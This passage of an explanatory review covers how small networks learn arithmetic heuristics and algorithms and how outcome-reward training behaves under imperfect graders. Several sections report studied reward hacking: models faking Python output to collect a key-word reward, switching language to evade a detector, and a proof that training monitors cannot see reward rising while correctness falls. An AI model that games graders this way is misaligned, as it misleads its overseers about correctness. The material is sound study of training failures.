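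|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit products for this place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy (%, rounded) | 91 | 40 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 | 100 |

The model never got an entire product right. It always got the last digit right and usually the first, but it did little better than guessing on the six middle digits.

That training run lasted only 2,000 updates, so a longer one might have helped. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained for longer on an easier task, multiplying two four-digit numbers. Their two-layer transformer levelled off at getting about 81 percent of digits and 1 percent of whole answers right, and was no better after 60 passes through the data. A 12-layer model did about equally badly.

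The loss for the units, the tens and the leading digit quickly fell to almost zero, and the loss for the hundreds followed. The loss for the other four digits levelled off, even though by then only those digits still gave the model anything to learn from. When the researchers changed single digits in the input, the model's predictions for the middle digits did not respond to some of the input digits that determine the correct values.

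The same small network can learn a method that works. It reached 99 percent accuracy when Bai and colleagues also trained it to predict the running total at each digit place (35, 79, 70, 35 and 9 for 247 × 385). It reached 100 percent when the training examples at first included written working, which they then removed a few tokens at a time. Training on answers alone had left the network where small changes to its weights didn't lead to the better method.

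The layout of the problem also matters. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a 12-layer transformer on products of numbers with up to five digits. In the ordinary format, it got 1 percent of the five-digit pairs right. Padding shorter numbers with leading zeros raised this to 59 percent, and writing the product backwards, units first, raised it to 2 percent. Doing both raised it to 100 percent. Together, the changes increase availability by making the right digits easier to find and combine, without altering the rules of multiplication.

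Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the long distances over which multiplication combines digits. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) objects that these distances come from writing the numbers in a line. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, so that every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 adjustable weights learned the steps from numbers with 2 to 6 binary digits. It then got every test product right, including products of numbers with 4,096 binary digits.

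Wei's experiment is good evidence that multiplication doesn't inherently require long-range connections. But the training data gave the correct result of every individual step, so the experiment isn't evidence that a network would find the algorithm from answers alone. Transformers with the same grid and training data learned the individual steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them.

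### Addition from the top down

Small transformers can learn addition in the opposite order from how people do it. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained models to add four numbers of up to three digits, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. Larger models and a pretrained one showed the same pattern. Writing the sum backwards did not change the order and slowed learning, although it helps with multiplication.

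Zhao and colleagues attribute the order to correlations in the training data. A large hundreds digit in any of the four numbers makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely, so a model can make progress by using one digit at a time. But a single number's units digit doesn't help predict the units digit of the sum. If the first number ends in 9, the sum is still equally likely to end in any digit, because the other three last digits are random.

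Once the model can roughly predict the carry, individual digits become correlated with the last digit of the sum. Suppose the four units digits add up to something between 20 and 29. If one of them is 0, the most likely total is 20, with a probability of 30 percent. If one of them is 9, the most likely totals are 22 and 23. The model can start to learn the last digit from these correlations. In the experiments, each sharp drop in the loss occurred as the model's predictions came to match one of them.

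An intervention provides stronger evidence than the timing. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the models never learned the lower digits. The random digits might have disrupted training, so the researchers also kept the correct answers but removed the loss for the thousands digit. With sums written backwards, the error for the three lower digits again stayed near 90 percent, which is what guessing would produce. These models therefore had to learn the approximate size of the sum before they could learn the rest.

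When one of the two numbers being multiplied has a single digit, the models learn the product's digits from both ends at once. Here the product's last digit has a simple correlation with the numbers being multiplied, since the product is even whenever either number is even.

### Performance under changed conditions

A model that learns in an unusual order may still end up with a good method. Zhao and colleagues tested addition models that were more than 97 percent accurate on ordinary sums. The models still got at least 95 percent right when tested on sums with the largest possible carries, on nearly identical numbers and on totals close to a multiple of 1,000.

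Results were worse for sorting. One model trained to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999 reached perfect accuracy on lists drawn the same way. But its accuracy stayed below 10 percent on lists in which every number has a different length, such as 15, 4, 5303, 920. These lists are rare because nine in ten numbers in that range have four digits. Only about one random list in 57,000 has four different lengths, so a training set of 100,000 lists would include about two, and the model could fail on them while barely raising its training loss.

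The researchers then balanced the data so that half the numbers had three digits and many began with the same digits. The final error on similar lists was 1.7 percent. In some of the remaining errors, the model combined two inputs into new numbers, for example by swapping the last digits of 6589 and 6682. These errors occurred in 6.6 percent of lists where the hundreds and units digits of two such numbers suggested opposite orders, and in 3.6 percent of lists where they agreed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to compare the digits in parallel, without a firm rule that earlier digits take priority.

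They also gave ten open language models word problems with more and more terms to add, and accuracy fell with each extra term. This is weaker evidence, since occasional slips would have the same effect.

### Grokking

A network can replace a poor method with a general one long after it appears to have finished learning. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible problems. After fewer than 1,000 updates, it got almost all the training problems right but did no better than chance on the other half. It barely improved on that half until about 100,000 updates, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The researchers called this late switch grokking.

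Nanda and colleagues divided the training of their network for addition modulo 113 into three phases. The network first memorised the training pairs. It then gradually built most of the circuit for the general method, a trigonometric formula, while its accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the final phase, when the network removed the memorised answers.

Both methods give the right answers on the training set, so prediction error alone is not an obvious reason to switch. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, find the reason in weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights:

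total loss = prediction error + (*α*/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

The network can lower its prediction error further by becoming more confident, which takes larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows because it has to store every additional example, whereas a general circuit needs the same weights for 2,000 examples as for 10,000. Memorising is quicker to learn, but above a critical amount of data the general circuit is more efficient, and training gradually shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the general one.

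Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks with the general circuit did not.

The amount of data affects both whether the switch happens and how long it takes. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, when the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of all possible problems, removing one percentage point increased the training time by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, accuracy on new problems rose almost together with training accuracy. For some complicated formulas, the network did not generalise within the allotted training, even with 95 percent of the problems. Model size can also matter. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), larger models needed more data to generalise.

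With weight decay, Power and colleagues' network needed less than half as much data as it did with most other changes to training. *Omnigrok* (2022) derives that grokking time is inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay. However, too much weight decay is harmful. In *NeuralGrok* (2025), a network with ten times the usual weight decay could neither memorise nor generalise.

It is less clear whether weight decay is essential. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar constraint, but Power and colleagues' million-update example used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves their explanation incomplete, and suspect that the training procedure itself has an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker.

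### When training moves beyond a heuristic

A network can also switch back from a general method to memorisation. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training it on a small subset of the same problems. Every answer in the subset was correct. Yet when the subset was below the critical amount of data, accuracy on the other problems fell to almost zero, because memorising so few answers was more efficient than using the general method. They call this ungrokking.

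These experiments concern memorised answers, whereas a heuristic also works on many new problems. The network needs nothing extra to handle more examples that the heuristic already gets right. If the efficiency argument carries over, an algorithm gains an advantage only from examples that the heuristic gets wrong, which the network must either keep failing or store as exceptions. This is consistent with the sorting model, which saw almost no lists with four different lengths and never learned to sort them.

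Such examples may still not be enough. Bai and colleagues' multiplication model got about 99 percent of its training products wrong, so training constantly pushed it to improve, but it remained stuck. It learned the middle digits only after the researchers trained it with the running totals or the written working.

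## What does an outcome reward do when a heuristic and an algorithm compete?

The multiplication models learned from correct answers that the researchers supplied, whereas reward training can reinforce a method only if the model sometimes uses it. Suppose a base model answers most problems with a heuristic and a few with an algorithm. The outcome reward then changes how often the model uses each method, and a short calculation gives the direction and speed of the change.

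### From advantages to shares

In GRPO, a response *i* that earns the reward *r*ᵢ has the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. The simplest model of the competition leaves out the division by it.

Call each way of answering a strategy. Strategy *i* has a share *x*ᵢ, the fraction of attempts on which the model uses it, and an average reward *r*ᵢ. Suppose a small training step multiplies each share by e^(*εr*ᵢ), where *ε* is the step size, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. As the steps get smaller, this becomes the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

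d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

Here *r̄* is the average reward over all attempts. A strategy's share grows when its own average reward is higher than that. Dividing both sides by *x*ᵢ shows that ln *x*ᵢ grows at the rate *r*ᵢ − *r̄*. For an algorithm A and a heuristic H, subtracting one rate from the other removes *r̄*:

d/d*t* ln(*x*_A / *x*_H) = *r*_A − *r*_H

The log of the ratio therefore changes at a constant rate, equal to the gap between the two average rewards.

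### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A model solves problems with five-digit answers, using an algorithm on 5 percent of its attempts and a heuristic on 95 percent. The heuristic starts out 19 times as common, so the two reach equal shares once the log of the algorithm-to-heuristic ratio has risen by ln 19, or 2.94. The time this takes is 2.94 divided by the gap. The time unit depends on the learning rate, so only comparisons between the rows are meaningful.

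| Grader | Algorithm's average reward | Heuristic's average reward | Gap | Time to equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 7.4 |
| Fraction of digits right | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 37 |
| Last digit only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | never |
| Exact match, algorithm with slips | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | never |

In the first row, the algorithm is always right and the heuristic is right 60 percent of the time. Their shares are equal after 7.4 time units, and the algorithm's share reaches 95 percent after another 7.4.

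The second grader gives credit for each correct digit. If the heuristic's wrong answers have four of the five digits right, its average reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. The algorithm still takes over, but five times more slowly, and a training run could easily end before then. Under the third grader, both strategies always earn full reward, so their shares don't change.

In the last row, the model makes mistakes when it carries out the algorithm. A procedure with twelve steps and a 5 percent chance of error at each step gives the right answer only about 54 percent of the time. The heuristic then earns slightly more under exact match, and the algorithm's share falls from 5 to 1 percent in 33 time units. The algorithm might be much better on longer problems, but this affects the reward only if the training set includes them.

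### What division by the standard deviation changes

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the difference between the first two rows. The second grader scores each digit, so when four correct digits of five earn 0.8, its reward is 0.8 + 0.2 × (exact match). GRPO's advantages don't change when every reward in a group is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same constant, a property that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses in its proofs. In a group with five right answers and three near misses, both graders give the right answers an advantage of 0.77 and the near misses −1.29. With large groups, the algorithm catches up with the heuristic after about 3.4 time units under either grader.

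This depends on the group containing only right answers and near misses that all score the same. If one of the three near misses is replaced by a response that scores zero, the per-digit grader gives advantages of 0.54 for the right answers, −0.08 for the two remaining near misses and −2.55 for the failure. Training then does almost nothing to discourage the near misses, whereas exact match would still give them −1.29. A base model that often produces useless answers could therefore keep its nearly right heuristic for some time under a per-digit grader, even with GRPO.

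In the other two rows, the division doesn't affect the outcome. When every response earns full reward, the advantages are still zero, and when the heuristic earns more, dividing the advantages by a positive number can't reverse their signs.

The division also changes how much each problem counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the size of the update for right-or-wrong rewards. If *k* of *G* responses are right, it is proportional to

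*σ* = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*

which is also the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the update is proportional to *σ*². A group of eight with one right answer has 66 percent of the influence of an evenly split group when GRPO divides, and 44 percent when it doesn't.

The pressure towards the algorithm comes from problems that the heuristic gets wrong. GRPO gives relatively more weight to those problems when they have few successes, but it also does so for problems with few failures. If one of eight responses to an easy problem uses the algorithm but makes an error, and the other seven are right, that response gets an advantage of −2.65.

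Extra weight also doesn't help if the algorithm never appears in the group. When the algorithm's share is 5 percent and only the algorithm can solve the problem, about 66 percent of groups of eight contain no right answer. Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update is then 54 percent of what it would be with very large groups.

Some versions of GRPO omit the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed one called Dr. GRPO, which also removes an adjustment for response length. With Dr. GRPO, the gap is again five times smaller under the per-digit grader than under exact match. Omitting the division may matter less when rewards are right-or-wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the two methods on a model with about a billion weights. The model solved 52.6 percent of test problems with standard GRPO, and 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two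 runs of Dr. GRPO. However, each run lasted only 80 steps, and the difference between methods was about as large as the variation between runs.

### Random grading errors

So far the grader has applied its rule without mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked what happens when it sometimes gives the wrong verdict at random. They describe the grader by two numbers: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the fraction of right answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR), the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. The difference between them is Youden's index:

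*J* = TPR − FPR

A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, and a grader that flips a coin has a *J* of 0. If the grader's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right, a strategy's average reward is FPR + *J* × (its accuracy). The FPR term is the same for every strategy, so the difference in average reward between two strategies is *J* times the difference in their accuracy.

Suppose a grader accepts 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. In the exact-match example, the algorithm then earns 0.9 on average and the heuristic 0.7. This halves the gap, so the two strategies take 14.7 time units to reach equal shares instead of 7.4. If the grader accepted 40 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, *J* would be −0.2 and the less accurate strategy would gain. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion with the standard deviation included. A positive *J*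 drives the share of wrong answers towards zero, a negative *J* drives it towards one, and when *J* is zero the share does not change systematically. They argue that as long as *J* is positive, random errors change how fast learning happens but not its end point.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts of the test programs. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of separate validation problems. The results are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

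| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction near zero is clear. The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker, because training ended before the noisy runs had caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have finished. The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 also differ, so *J* alone doesn't determine the speed. Accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues' formula for the last phase of training predicts the reverse, but the standard deviation early in training could explain the difference. When most answers are wrong and the grader accepts no wrong ones, rewards are rare, so their standard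 deviation is small and each reward has a large advantage.

The prediction about fate also requires training without a KL penalty, a common addition that penalises a model for moving away from the base model. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers. In the simple version of the worked example, a penalty of strength *β* changes the equation to

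d/d*t* ln(*x*_A / *x*_H) = gap − *β* × (change in the log ratio since the start)

The shares stop changing once their log ratio has shifted by gap/*β*. With *β* = 0.05 and a perfect grader, the algorithm's share ends at 99 percent. With a *J* of 0.2, the gap is 0.08 and the algorithm's share never exceeds 21 percent, however long training continues.

Rad and colleagues count the heuristic's answers as correct on any problem it solves, so training can succeed completely by their definition without strengthening the algorithm.

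### Strategies that earn the same reward

The replicator equation keeps the ratio between two equally rewarded strategies fixed. Ordinary gradient training, which adjusts the model's weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, can change that ratio. If the model has one adjustable score for each strategy, and a softmax converts the scores into the probability of using each strategy (its share), then each score changes in proportion to the strategy's advantage and its current share, because a strategy that the model uses more often supplies more of the samples.

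Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that in this setup, any strategy that earns less than the best average reward eventually disappears. They also prove that among the strategies that earn the best reward, a more common one keeps increasing its lead over a rarer one. Rad and colleagues go further and find that the correct strategy with the largest initial share eventually replaces all the others. *Multi-Reward Hacking* proves a similar result for two equally rewarded strategies under GRPO, with or without the division.

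Suppose the heuristic has a 76 percent share, the algorithm has 4 percent, and guesses that get no reward have the other 20 percent. The last-digit grader always gives the heuristic and the algorithm full reward. By the time the guesses have fallen to 1 percent, the heuristic has 98 percent and the algorithm has 1.1 percent. The algorithm has lost almost three quarters of its share even though the grader never rejected its answers. The shares change more slowly as the guesses disappear.

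Rare strategies are also slower to benefit from a higher reward. In the first row of the worked example, the algorithm still wins eventually under ordinary gradient training without the division, but it would take 31 time units to catch up with the heuristic, compared with 7.4 under the replicator equation.

A strategy that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, because both kinds of update multiply by the current share. Rad and colleagues conclude that this type of training can reweight the ways of reasoning a base model already has but can't reliably add new ones. In practice, a small share can have the same effect as none. Each of their runs sampled about 160,000 responses, so a strategy the model used once in a million attempts would most likely never have appeared.

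### Which assumptions fail in a real network?

These calculations treat strategies as separate, so that making one more likely affects the others only by taking away some of their share. In a real network, strategies share weights. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what this changes. They study wrong answers that a grader accepts alongside right ones, but their algebra works for any two kinds of answer with the same reward, including a heuristic's and an algorithm's right answers. For each kind of answer, let *s* be the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the log of its probability fastest. The heuristic's share of the accepted answers, *q*, grows when

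(*s*_H − *s*_A) · (*s*_A − *s*_N) + *q* |*s*_H − *s*_A|² > 0

where N stands for rejected answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q* if the directions stay the same. The first is positive when changes that favour the algorithm's answers over rejected ones also favour the heuristic's answers over the algorithm's.

If the strategies are fully separate, the first term is −1 and the second is 2*q*, so the heuristic gains exactly when it has more than half of the accepted answers. This is the rule that the more common strategy wins. If the strategies share weights, the first term can take other values, and a rare strategy can gain on a common one. For example, the algorithm might gain if the heuristic's successes strengthen parts of the network that both use, such as those that read the digits. The formula allows for this but doesn't determine how often it happens.

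The assumption has a more basic problem when the model answers without writing out its reasoning, because a network doesn't necessarily choose one strategy per attempt. In the arithmetic circuits of pretrained models, many rules contribute to the same answer at once, so the attempts may not divide up by strategy. The equations fit better when a model writes out its reasoning and the chosen method is visible in the text.

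Assuming independent errors is also unrealistic for many graders. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. A strategy that produces such programs earns a reliable reward, and *J* doesn't show which strategy that is because it averages over all answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, errors that a model can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse even if they are rare at first.

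Even random errors don't always have the predicted effect. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards on some of the training questions. With 40 percent of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed. That corresponds to an average *J* of 0.4, at which it should have learned more slowly but in the right direction.

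Rad and colleagues model each prompt as a separate competition, which assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. The Qwen result also conflicts with this assumption. On a question with reversed rewards, *J* is −1, so without transfer the model would get worse on 40 percent of its training questions and show no change on test questions. But it improved greatly on the test, so what it learned on some questions carried over to others. The gains on validation problems in Rad and colleagues' own experiment are also evidence of transfer.

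Barzdukas and colleagues show that this transfer can apply to a model's choice of strategy. They first used supervised training to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, two ways of responding to multiple-choice questions. When the model began with "I am Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. When it began with "I am Bob", it did the opposite. It used each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. The model came to use Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on these questions rose from 40 to 63 percent. When the same questions were labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero.

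The researchers built the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such transfer is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. If a model's choice of method depends on the kind of problem, it can learn to use the algorithm on hard problems and keep using the heuristic on easy ones. If it instead uses each method at the same rate on every kind of problem, as the worked example assumes, training on a minority of problems that only the algorithm solves can change how it answers all of them.

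## What happens when the grader accepts nearly right answers, key words or weakly tested code?

If a grader gives near misses full reward, training should stop pushing the model towards exact answers once almost every response is at least a near miss. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding one kind of error at a time to an exact grader.

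The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. The models wrote out their working before answering. At each of 500 training steps, the model answered 64 new questions four times each. The researchers set the difficulty so that both models started with about 20 percent of answers right and reached about 90 percent with the exact grader.

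They added four types of error:

- **Random errors.** The grader accepts 20 or 50 percent of wrong answers, or rejects that share of right ones.
- **Format errors.** It rejects right answers if the response contains a common marker that opens a displayed formula. In another version, it rejects them if the marker is missing.
- **Near misses.** It accepts any answer whose relative error, |answer − truth| / |truth|, is below a threshold of 0.1 or 1.
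- **Key words.** It accepts any response that contains a certain word, either "Certainly" or "python".

With a threshold of 0.1, the grader accepts anything between 71.67 and 87.60 in the example. Rounding each number to the nearest ten gives 330 − 990 + 740 = 80, which passes. With a threshold of 1, any positive number below 159.27 passes.

The table gives the percentage of right answers on 500 separate questions, by an exact count.

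| Grading error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
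| Rejects right answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts relative errors below 0.1 | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts relative errors below 1 | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and wrongly rejected formats mostly delay learning. The Qwen results fit that conclusion well. OLMo was still 9 to 14 points behind in two of these runs when training ended, so whether it would have caught up is less certain.

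When a grader's errors depend on an answer's format, a model can avoid them by changing how it writes. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that kept the language detector from identifying the text as English. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

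### Why near-miss credit stalls training

With near-miss credit, the grader accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off. If the grader accepts 99 percent of responses, only about 4 percent of groups of four contain a rejected one. In the other groups, every response has an advantage of zero. At 69 percent accuracy, about three-quarters of groups would still contain both right and wrong answers under an exact grader, assuming all questions are equally hard.

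Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, saw the same stall on a different task. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to say whether an access-control policy allows an action and to cite the features that decided it. A program could calculate exactly which features mattered. When the reward depended only on the decision, almost every response earned full marks at once, and 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal. The quality of the cited reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.714. Training on the exact score raised it to an average of 0.871.

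Egashira and colleagues' models did not come to rely only on estimation when near misses earned credit. A rough estimate almost never matches the exact answer to three or more decimal places, so Qwen must have calculated most of the 69.2 percent of answers it got right. The reward provided no incentive to remove its remaining errors.

Much of Qwen's improvement may also have come from answering more consistently. Before training, it got 53.3 percent right when the researchers made its token choices less random, compared with 20.6 percent at the usual setting. That difference equals about two-thirds of the gain from near-miss training with a threshold of 0.1. The share of questions on which at least one of OLMo's 16 answers was right fell from 75.8 percent before training to 70.4 percent after near-miss training, but rose to 96.2 percent after exact training.

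The researchers did not examine the models' circuits, and they tested the models only on sums of the same kind and difficulty. The results therefore don't show whether near-miss credit changed how the models add, or whether the models would have failed on longer sums. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding near misses can fail to make an unreliable procedure reliable, but only indirect evidence about whether the models use heuristics.

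Accuracy did fall in some other runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been further trained to follow instructions, lost accuracy during training at every threshold except 0.0001, where its accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them did little to encourage improvement. That better explains why accuracy would stop rising than why it would fall. In a run with Dr. GRPO, accuracy was flat until about step 200, then fell slightly as close but wrong answers became more common.

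Some real graders are about as lenient as one with a threshold of 0.0001. According to *Checking the Checkers*, an audit of mathematics graders called *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. That grader would accept 95,096 for 247 × 385, which is 95,095.

### Why a lopsided tolerance can be worse

Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of accepted answers, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo.

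If a grader accepts errors in only one direction, it may push the model towards overestimating or underestimating. For example, suppose a model's answers scatter around the value it aims for, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the truth. If the grader accepts errors of up to 10 percent in either direction, the model earns full reward almost every time by aiming at the truth. If the grader accepts only answers from the truth to 10 percent above it, aiming at the truth succeeds half the time, and aiming 5 percent too high succeeds about 95 percent of the time.

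An exact answer still earns full reward under both graders, but a model that isn't yet exact can now earn more by making a consistent mistake. The calculation only illustrates this incentive, because the models in the experiment did written arithmetic and didn't aim at a value. It also shows that the initial error rate is a poor guide, since the narrower range accepts fewer wrong answers but is no longer centred on the correct one.

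### Key words and conditional advantage

When the word "Certainly" earned an automatic reward, the models opened with it and then mostly solved the problem correctly. When "python" earned the same reward, they wrote Python-like code and made up its output, since they had no way to run it. In one example, the made-up answer was −33.0534 instead of 79.637.

To predict such differences, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern *t*:

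*C*(*t*) = average of *A*\*(*y*) over all responses *y* that contain *t*

Here *A*\* is the advantage an exact grader would have given. In a group of four with one right answer, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A phrase's conditional advantage is 0.58 if it appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers. The measure therefore shows whether responses with the phrase tend to be better or worse than the rest.

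The researchers collected 9,216 responses from OLMo before training and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of them. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a grader that accepted any response containing one chosen phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Responses with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
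| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct working, and training then stalled because every response earned full reward. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and OLMo ended up repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" has about as poor a conditional advantage, but it was less common at the start. This phrase disappeared as OLMo improved, and final accuracy was close to that of normal training.

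The outcome for "let me verify" is surprising if strategies are separate, because a response with that phrase always earns full reward and its share should grow. The formula from Moya and colleagues, which allows for shared weights, offers an explanation. Common accepted errors can reinforce themselves, but rare ones spread mainly when learning right answers also favours them, and a negative conditional advantage makes that unlikely.

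A key word also has to be rewarded reliably to cause a full collapse. When "python" was rewarded only 80 percent of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. This makes sense because an 80 percent chance of reward is better than what a model gets from doing the sums if it gets 20 percent of them right, but worse if it gets 90 percent right. When "python" was rewarded half the time, the models did not exploit it.

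### What the training reward can hide

These failures look like success if we measure only the reward. Moya and colleagues show that reward can rise while correctness falls. This happens when the grader accepts more responses, but the share of right answers among them shrinks by a larger factor than acceptance grows. For example, suppose acceptance rises from 50 to 60 percent of responses, while errors rise from 20 to 40 percent of accepted responses. Right answers then fall from 40 to 36 percent of all responses.

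They also prove that no monitor can reliably detect the problem from the prompts, responses and verdicts recorded in training. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were right, so detecting the problem requires an independent check of correctness.

When Egashira and colleagues used an exact grader at one step in ten, the stalls largely disappeared, but preventing the "python" collapse required exact grading at every other step. In most cases the models kept producing the rewarded pattern but combined it with correct reasoning. The inexact grader then accepted every answer, which gave the model nothing to learn from, so it learned from the exactly graded steps.

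### Errors that a model can't learn to trigger

*Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies and concludes that the effect of an error depends mainly on whether the model can find and reproduce whatever triggers it. Random errors offer nothing to find. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of responses. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

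(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*

At a reversal rate of 20 percent, the average update is still in the right direction and 60 percent of its usual size, before any limits on update size. In the experiment, the average test score stayed within 1 point of normal training at reversal rates up to 20 percent and within about 2 points at 30 percent, but dropped substantially at 40 percent. The uncertainty is considerable because validation used only 90 problems, and the data at 20 percent are compatible with a loss of almost 3 points.

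Reversing the results for individual responses did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At a rate of 10 percent, the final score was 86.3 with individual reversals, 88.3 with whole-group reversals and 88.4 with normal training. Reversing a whole group still separates right responses from wrong ones, though in the wrong order, while individual reversals can mix them together. Only two runs tested individual reversals, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

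Other studies found larger losses. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with wrong reference answers and found no safe level of error. *Checking the Checkers* puts the average loss on five benchmarks at 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. The wrong references were the model's own wrong answers, so the grader consistently rewarded mistakes the model was likely to make. When rewards are reversed at random, the rewards for a particular mistake tend to cancel out.

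Even truly random grading errors can substantially reduce accuracy in some training set-ups. According to *Checking the Checkers*, such errors reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which left out a common limit on how far one update can change the model. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the grader's two error rates from a small labelled sample and corrects the updates accordingly. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, which is false when the grader accepts near misses or key words.

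### Weak code tests

When a model writes a program, the grader can test a general procedure directly, but only on the inputs in its tests. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the largest number comes last in all three tests. A program that just returns the last number passes all three, even though the heuristic is visible in its code.

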